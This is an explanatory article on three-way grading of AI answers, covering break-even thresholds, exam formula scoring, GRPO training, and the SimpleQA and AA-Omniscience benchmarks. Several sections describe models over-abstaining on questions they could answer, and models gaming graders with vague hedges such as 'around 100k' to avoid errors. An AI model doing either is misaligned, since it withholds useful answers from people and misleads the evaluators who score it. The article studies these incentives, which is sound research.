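# Three-way grading of AI answers and the incentive to choose the safe middle category

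## How a middle grade changes what it pays to answer

Three-way grading scores the answers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A grader (a person, a program or a second language model) marks each answer as correct, wrong or in a middle category. The middle category usually holds abstentions, such as "I don't know" and other refusals to commit to an answer. Some graders also use it for partly correct answers. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, add up the grades to rank models. Training procedures use the same grades as rewards, so that the model gives high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

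The middle category is meant to give "I don't know" a higher score than a wrong answer. But a model can get that fixed score without knowing anything, so a scheme that stops it from inventing answers might also train it to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. The strength of that incentive depends first of all on the scores assigned to the three grades.

### One question, two graders

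In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Suppose a grader awards 1 point for the right date and 0 for anything else. A model with no information has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, so a guess scores about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is more than 0 whenever the answer has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues state as a formal result that, under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They add that most popular benchmarks grade this way.

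Now let the grader separate abstentions from errors. A correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the error penalty. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − λ(1 − p),

and it equals the 0 points for abstaining when

p = λ/(1 + λ).

This value is the break-even threshold, t. A model maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining when it is below.

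| Error penalty λ | Break-even threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly pairs the threshold 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

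The rule is much older than language models. Chow published it in 1970 for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input and may decline to do so. In Chow's version an error costs 1 and declining costs c, and the program should give its best label only when the probability of that label exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the program should answer above 0.8. Whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. A model can thus do well under three-way grading without a precise estimate of its own reliability, so long as it knows which side of the threshold it is on. (A grader that wants the number itself needs a proper scoring rule, which pays best on average when the model reports its true belief.)

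Some graders reward abstention instead of penalizing errors, giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The incentives are the same, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −λ. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The scale does change how large a result looks, however. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when to answer at t = 0.9 and found a difference of 0.006 points per question on the scale that rewards abstention. The same difference is 0.063 on the error-penalty scale.

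The right value of λ depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented load limit for an elevator. Under a penalty of 1, a guess with a 51% chance of being right is worth giving in both cases.

### What exam candidates do with the blank option

Multiple-choice examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. Candidates could gain marks by guessing, so examiners introduced formula scoring. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) describes the method. If each question has C options, a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses 1/(C − 1) of a mark, and a blank scores zero. With five options, a wrong answer therefore loses 1/4 of a mark. A candidate who guesses blindly is right one time in five, so the expected score is 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0, the same as for a blank.

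In the terms used above, λ = 1/4 gives t = 0.2, the success rate of a blind guess on a five-option question, so a candidate with any reason to prefer one option should answer. Frary's example is a candidate who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option in each. Guessing among the remaining three should yield 5 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. Budescu and Bar-Hillel showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that for a candidate who maximises expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. Frary notes that misinformation is the exception, because a candidate who has confidently ruled out the correct option loses by answering.

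Exams of this type are therefore a good place to look for people who decline too much, and many people do. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) describes an earlier study by Higham and Arnold in which psychology students answered every question but marked each answer either to count for points or as a guess. To maximise their scores, they should have held back about 10% of their answers, but they held back 25%. The gap hardly changed over three exams, although they saw their results each time. A small bonus for correct answers they had held back may have inflated the figure, but Higham had found similar results without one. When Arnold and colleagues told participants afterwards how many answers they should have held back and had them sort their answers again, scores rose in all three of their experiments.

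It is less certain how much candidates know about the questions they leave blank. Cross and Frary (1977) found that candidates who went back to questions they had skipped did better than chance, and that the gain was related to personality. Angoff and Schrader (1984), using large samples, concluded that such answers were no better than chance, but Albanese (1986) reanalysed their data and found above-chance success in one phase. In the Turkish university entrance exam, which has five options and a penalty of 1/4, the excess caution is measurable but small. Akyol, Key and Krishna, writing for VoxEU, estimate that able men skipped a question unless they were about 26% sure of an answer, and able women unless they were about 27% sure, against a break-even threshold of 20%. An answer that is 26% likely to be right earns only about 0.075 points on average, so a candidate loses little by skipping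 it.

These gaps are one reason for a long dispute over whether penalties are fair. If two candidates know the same amount and one is more timid, the penalty lowers the timid candidate's score. Most of the research compares men and women. In Baldiga's experiment, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, everybody answered every question when there was no penalty for errors. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied Chile's national entrance exam before and after it dropped its penalty. A large gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did gaps in scores, mainly among strong candidates.

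However, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with more than 500 economics students in Spain, found that penalties did not harm women. Akyol and colleagues calculate that removing the Turkish penalty would barely change the share of men among top scorers. They also calculate that raising it from 0.25 to 1 point would make the ranking more precise by about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions.

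The fairness dispute rests on a question of measurement. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, found formula scoring clearly superior under a particular assumption about candidates' behaviour. According to Frary's summary of a 1975 article, the assumption is that candidates would otherwise have guessed at random on the questions they left blank. If so, the penalty removes only noise. If candidates leave blank questions they half know, it also removes information about their knowledge, and the score comes to measure temperament as well. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, call the practice "irrational" and prefer simply counting right answers. Their method suits language models less well than exams, because a chatbot's wrong answer, unlike one on an exam sheet, may mislead someone.

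### Justified abstention, over-abstention and vagueness

A model is justified in abstaining when its chance of being right is below the break-even threshold, and it over-abstains when its chance is above the threshold. The two cases cannot be told apart from the wording of the reply. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, answering "I don't know" is justified when an error loses 9 points but is over-abstention when an error loses 1.

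Vague answers that exploit the grader are a separate problem. A model asked for a birthday might reply "sometime in autumn". That claim is true in Kalai's case, but it avoids the risk of naming a day. Depending on its instructions, a grader may count the reply as correct, partly correct or an abstention. If vague answers score higher than exact ones, training can make answers vaguer without making the model more candid about what it does not know. Changing λ may not help, because the problem is how the grader classifies replies.

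Graders sometimes count a reply as an abstention even though the model never said it was abstaining. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models under a stated scoring rule and used a language-model judge to grade them. The judge classed 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as undeclared abstentions. For three of the four model families, nearly every abstention was undeclared. A reported abstention rate therefore depends partly on the grading method, though these results don't prove that training rewarded vague replies. For another model in the study, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit declaration counted 1%.

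Even a perfectly counted abstention rate cannot separate justified abstention from over-abstention. Suppose two models each decline 40 of 100 questions, with λ = 1. When made to answer those 40, one gets 4 right and the other gets 30 right. The first model was justified in declining, on the whole, but the second lost 20 points by declining (30 right minus 10 wrong). Both models still have the same abstention rate, 40%, and the same coverage (the share of questions a model answers), 60%.

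Coverage becomes informative together with accuracy on the questions answered. On the scale where an abstention earns 0, a model's average score is

coverage × (accuracy − t)/(1 − t).

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 of them right scores 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36 at λ = 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, which beats any model whose accuracy is below t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a model avoids all mistakes but provides no answers. The formula doesn't measure how a model would have answered the questions it declined, so an evaluator needs another test for that.

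In one such test, the evaluator asks the model the declined questions again, forbids abstention, and compares the share of right answers with t. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) did this with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model was right on 10.9% of the questions it had declined, against 53.8% of those it had chosen to answer. At any error penalty above about an eighth of a point, abstaining on the declined questions was better on average than answering them.

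OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, declined 483 of 500 questions when Moon stated a threshold of 0.5 and allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain". Its forced answers to the 483 were right 32% of the time. That average is below the threshold, but it doesn't justify abstaining on every question, because the group can still contain many that the model would very probably get right. Moon also built an external filter from each model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true, corrected against questions with known answers. Averaged over the 12 model versions, the filter passed 46% of the same 500 questions at the same threshold, and 71% of the answers it passed were correct. The filter did not always carry over from one set of questions to another, but these results show that a group with a low average can include many questions worth answering.

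Forcing exam candidates to go back and answer the questions they left blank gives them a second attempt at those questions and only one at the rest. Higham avoided this by using the procedure described above, in which students answer everything once and mark which answers should count, and got very similar results. Forcing a language model to answer has a different weakness, because changing the prompt to forbid abstention can also change the answer.

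Evaluators of a trained model can instead check how it performed before training. If the earlier version reliably solved a question that the trained version declines, the model had the ability and training has probably suppressed its use. A single correct answer might be luck, so evaluators need to sample the earlier version several times on each question. They can also measure the model's confidence first and offer the choice to abstain later. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to such data to find the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If that point is above t, and the confidence figures match actual accuracy, the model is too cautious.

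### How training turns grades into habits

Reinforcement learning changes a model according to the scores of its own answers. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an update to the model's internal weights makes that answer more or less probable in future. The method in most of the experiments on abstention is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and judges each against the others. The advantage of answer i, which sets the direction and strength of the update, is

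Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The table gives the advantages for groups of eight answers under right-or-wrong rewards (1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else) and under a three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1.

| Eight answers to one question | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
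|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 1 abstention, 4 wrong | right or wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 correct, 1 abstention, 4 wrong | three-way | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | right or wrong | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | three-way | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 7 correct, 1 abstention | either | +0.38 | −2.65 | none |

Under right-or-wrong rewards, an abstention never scores above the group's average. Under the three-way reward, it does whenever that average is below 0, which happens when there are fewer than λ correct answers for every wrong one. This is the same break-even threshold, applied to the model's success rate within the group. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, derives the 0.5 threshold for the +1, 0, −1 reward this way. Based on the rewards alone, training should teach a model to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones.

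Two features of the method can prevent that result. First, all questions share one set of weights, so a strong push towards "I don't know" on a hard question can also make the model more likely to abstain on an easy one. Second, the correction depends on variety within the group. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that a question pushes the model towards the higher-reward response of two only while its group is likely to contain both. Once all eight samples are abstentions, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question no longer pushes the model back towards answering, however easy it is.

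Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers earn the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the group with seven wrong answers, it raises the advantage of the single abstention from 0.875 to 2.65. Some researchers leave the division out for this reason, although this also weakens the signal from the rare correct answer to a hard question. Bottman and Oblomkov train without it and report that restoring it moves the point at which their models change behaviour.

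Standard GRPO also includes a KL anchor, which penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was at the start of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for each next piece of text differ from those of the reference copy. This divergence is multiplied by a constant, β, and subtracted from the quantity that training maximises. If the starting model seldom abstained, switching to constant abstention incurs a large penalty, so a high β should slow that switch, but it should also slow useful changes.

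Developers differ in how strictly they use the KL term, which keeps the model close to a reference copy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference copy with the latest version of the model, so the reference changes as training proceeds. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools in mathematics, omits the KL term. Without it, the rewards are the only part of the objective that can keep the model near its original willingness to answer.

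## Two benchmarks with a middle grade: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Some public benchmarks for language models already give abstentions their own grade. OpenAI published one, SimpleQA, in 2024, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, published another, AA-Omniscience, in 2025. Both consist of short factual questions with a single answer and use a language model as the grader. They turn the grades into scores differently, so a guess that raises a model's score on one can lower it on the other.

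### How SimpleQA grades an answer

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote the questions and kept only those on which at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A ChatGPT model compares each new answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers any reply that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

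A hedged answer gets full credit if it is right. For example, when asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model can reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that it isn't sure, and the grader marks the reply correct. If the model lists several possible pairs of names, the grader marks the reply incorrect even when one pair is right. "Malia" alone is also incorrect, but "Malia, and I'm not sure about the other one" counts as not attempted.

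Adding one word to a numerical answer can change its grade. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is graded "incorrect", while "around 100k" is graded "not attempted" because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A model trained against this grader could learn to put "around" in front of doubtful numbers, which is the kind of vagueness described in the previous section.

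Later graders define the middle category differently. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, counts a reply as not attempted if it wavers between several candidates without settling on one. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats even a random guess as an attempt. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) puts very vague answers in the middle category but marks incomplete ones incorrect. Abstention rates from these graders are not comparable, even when the three labels are the same.

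### What the F-score rewards

Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this is

F = 2C/(N + A).

Suppose a model answers one more question and has probability p of getting it right. A rises by 1 either way and C rises by p on average, so the expected score becomes 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1). That is higher than before whenever

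p > C/(N + A) = F/2.

The break-even threshold is therefore half of the model's own F-score. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right, its F-score is 60/160 = 0.375, and any further guess with more than an 18.75% chance of being right should raise it. If the model guesses on 20 more questions with a 25% chance on each, it would get 5 more right and 15 more wrong on average, which would raise its F-score to 70/180, or 0.389. With an error penalty of 1, the same guesses would lower the model's score by 10 points on average.

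Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which Adam Kalai pointed out to them, and prove that guessing always raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% sure of its answer. The actual threshold is usually much lower, because it is half the model's F-score, and the models in their paper scored far below the maximum of 1. The threshold was 0.19 for GPT-4o, almost the same as on a five-option exam that deducts a quarter of a mark for each error, and 0.04 for Claude 3 Haiku.

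The table gives results for five of the eight models tested. The last column, calculated from the reported percentages, shows the score under an error penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
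| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini answered nine questions in ten incorrectly and Claude 3 Haiku only one in five. GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores 15 points lower under the penalty. All eight models score below zero in the last column, so a model that declined every question would have ranked first on that measure, despite having the lowest possible F-score, 0.

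Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding the loophole by penalizing errors, but this requires choosing the size of the penalty, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

### AA-Omniscience and its index

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) took up that suggestion and set the penalty at 1. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the benchmark's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models taking the test are instructed to be clear if they do not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions do not include the penalty for a wrong answer.

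The grader, originally a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses four grades. In one of its examples, a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain of the exact value counts as not attempted. The boundary between partly correct and incorrect is less clear in another example, where giving a software version as "1.5" is incorrect because the reference is "1.5.0".

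A reply that admits ignorance can also include a guess without being graded incorrect. In one sample reply, the model writes that it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it "could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The reference answer is Carl Ginet, and the reply is graded "not attempted".

The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

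Partly correct answers and abstentions both earn 0. If an answer can only be right or wrong, this is the +1, 0, −1 scheme with its break-even threshold of 0.5. When partly correct answers are also possible, the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 30% chance of being wrong earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

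A model that always abstains scores 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. They propose a penalty of 0.5 as a possible remedy, which would lower the break-even threshold to one third. A model that answers everything and gets half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstains would still score 0.

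Models have since improved enough that always abstaining is a poor strategy on this index. The best score in 2025 was 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the version that the firm launched in October 2026, which now calls the index the net score. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions, dropped those that had become too easy, and changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna.

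### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator contains every question that the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not the share of all answers that are wrong. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Accuracy alone would rank Grok 4 as equal to GPT-5, but Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly.

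A model that always abstains has no incorrect answers, so its rate is 0%, the best possible. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-class models. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size, so a model this small probably knew few of the answers and reached 1% by abstaining on nearly every question.

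The rate also has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can rise when a model replaces abstentions with correct answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. It then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined and makes the same 10 errors. The rate is now 10/20, or 50%, because each abstention replaced by a correct answer makes the denominator smaller. A model optimized only for this rate should therefore never attempt a question it could decline. Accuracy has the opposite defect, since it never falls when a model guesses instead of declining.

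Artificial Analysis includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Of the index's 100 points, 10 depend on accuracy and 5 on the hallucination rate, so a model that declined every question would collect 5 of the 15 points. A strong model with 600 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and 360 abstentions out of 1,000 earns 10.50 points. If it attempts 10 of the questions it had declined and gets 5 right, its score drops to 10.48. With 7 right, it rises to 10.52. The model breaks even if it gets about 0.59 of the added answers right, a somewhat stricter threshold than that of the net score. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon appeared in September 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed the model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

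### Frontier models in late 2026

The newest hallucination rates, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026), are 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

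Accuracy equals (n + h)/(1 + h), where n is the net score and h is the rate, both written as fractions. Carbon's accuracy was therefore (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. Argon was outside the top three on net score, where third place scored 46, so its accuracy was below 49%. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra's accuracy was about 65% or higher.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
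|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 65% or more | about 21% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | below 49% | 2–4% |

Astra's 59% looks much less alarming when considered with its accuracy, but a real difference remains. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

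### Retreat or knowledge of limits?

Carbon does not seem to have achieved its low rate by avoiding answers. It answered well over half of the questions correctly, and it was right on about 93% of those where it gave either a correct or a wrong answer. Opus got about 7 more questions per hundred right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, Carbon would have declined questions it had roughly a 35% chance of getting right, which is the better choice under the net score. But they probably don't know the same facts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

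Argon is harder to judge. It declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions. Carbon, which Google released a month later, had a share of correct answers roughly 10 points higher. The published totals don't show whether Carbon had learned those additional facts or Argon knew many of them too but didn't give them as answers.

Progress on both measures is easier to interpret. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 8 points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Extra caution could explain the lower hallucination rate but not the higher accuracy.

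Forcing Argon to answer the questions it declined would show whether it abstains too often. If it answered 70% of a sizeable group of them correctly, then it should have attempted that group, given the benchmark's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

Repeated questioning could help to find such a group. Wei and colleagues asked the models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that a model's most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it recurred. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. If Argon gave the same answer in 80 of 100 forced attempts at a question it normally declines, that question would be a candidate for over-abstention, and the reference answer would show whether the model was right. The evaluator would also need to count partly correct answers and abstentions separately, because the hallucination rate treats them alike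 and a model can lower it as effectively by rounding answers off as by admitting ignorance.

Even with all these data, a ranking would show only how a model behaves, not what reward Google or OpenAI used in training. A low hallucination rate could come from a three-way reward, from training examples in which a model admits ignorance, or from following the benchmark's instruction to do so more closely. Safety refusals also lower the rate, because the grader counts them as not attempted. To separate these causes, researchers need to change the payoffs while keeping the model and the questions the same.

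## Stating the penalty in the question

Asking a model the same questions under different stated scoring rules can show how payoffs affect abstention. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models this way in a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026. The experiment supports the argument in their 2025 preprint that language models keep inventing answers partly because the main benchmarks reward guessing.

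### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, B earns every point A earns, plus a point for each lucky guess. Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and the version they release. If they follow the scores, they will keep choosing B, even if they don't want a model that guesses when it is unsure.

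In their view, extra benchmarks for hallucinations (confident falsehoods) would do little to change this. They say a single test can cure a model of opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other benchmarks, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on almost all of them. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, since a guess still scores better than an admission of ignorance when the search finds nothing.

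The proof that guessing always wins is short. Suppose that a question has a finite number of possible replies and that at least one reply other than an abstention is correct. The model may be unsure which one, so let p(r) be the probability, in the model's view, that reply r is correct. Because at least one reply must be correct, these probabilities add up to at least 1:

Σ p(r) ≥ 1.

At least one reply must have p(r) > 0. Under right-or-wrong grading, that reply's expected score is p(r), while every abstention scores 0. Some guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

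Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common this kind of grading is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two are the leaderboards for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together the four cover ten benchmarks, and nine of these give no credit for "I don't know".

| Benchmarks | How a reply earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
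|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Right option in a multiple-choice question | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Right option or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Same value as the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Right option or same meaning as the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Code that passes the tests | None |
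| WildBench | Mark from 1 to 10 from a language-model judge | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing, because an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer. Its instructions to the judge assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with flaws such as hallucinations.

The situation has changed a little since that survey. Artificial Analysis now counts a hallucination rate towards its general ranking. Kalai and colleagues also mention a net score that deducts a point for each error, used in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. They consider it arguably better than plain accuracy, but its 50% threshold doesn't suit every use.

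Kalai and colleagues use two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, as an example of accuracy favoring the wrong model. They ran both on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
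| o4-mini | never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the question alone, o4-mini leads on accuracy although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. An error penalty of only 0.08 would be enough to wipe out its lead. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini comes out slightly ahead, so o4-mini's earlier advantage didn't come from knowing more. (In an OpenAI blog post, Kalai and colleagues give older figures with the same pattern: accuracy of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for the GPT-5 model, which declined 52% of the questions.)

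The forced answers can also be used to check whether the model abstained too often. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right, a success rate of 9% on the additional attempts. Abstaining on those questions was therefore justified, on average, at any penalty above roughly a tenth of a point for a wrong answer.

However, this comparison weakens one part of the argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on the plain questions, so developers do not choose models by accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how strongly it has influenced any developer.

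### Open-rubric questions

An examiner can deduct points for errors without telling the model, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For a threshold of 0.75, they add instructions, which Moon reproduces, to abstain "if probability of being correct is < 75%", and an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3, but they find a reward for abstaining easier to understand. For a threshold of 0, the instructions are never to abstain and to make a best guess.

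Their main objection to a hidden penalty is that models have to guess how many points an error loses. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one answers whenever its confidence is above 50% and the other only when it is above 75%. The first scores higher if the hidden penalty is 1, and the second if it is 3, so the ranking would depend on which developer happened to guess the penalty.

If the question states the penalty, the same model can do best at every penalty value by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Stating the penalty also makes the choice of value less contentious, since even an arbitrary or random one gives every model the same clear task. Exams with negative marking, such as India's JEE entrance exam for engineering colleges, also announce the rule in advance.

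They want to add this text to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because developers can easily ignore a new benchmark devoted to hallucinations. A model could then guess when the penalty for errors is low and abstain when it is high, without losing its place in the ranking.

### Four models and a consistency check

The experiment tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although Wei and colleagues designed it to favour models that skip questions when they are unsure. (The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.)

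The technique is a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. When the stated penalty is 0, abstaining can never help, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

Each model answered with and without the check, both with no scoring rule in the question and with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average scores for penalties of 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0, the score equals accuracy.

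| Model | Consistency check | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
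| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, with no rule stated and no penalty, the check lowers every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who wants a high accuracy figure would therefore leave the check out. With an open rubric, the check raises every model's score at all four penalties, including 3 and 9.

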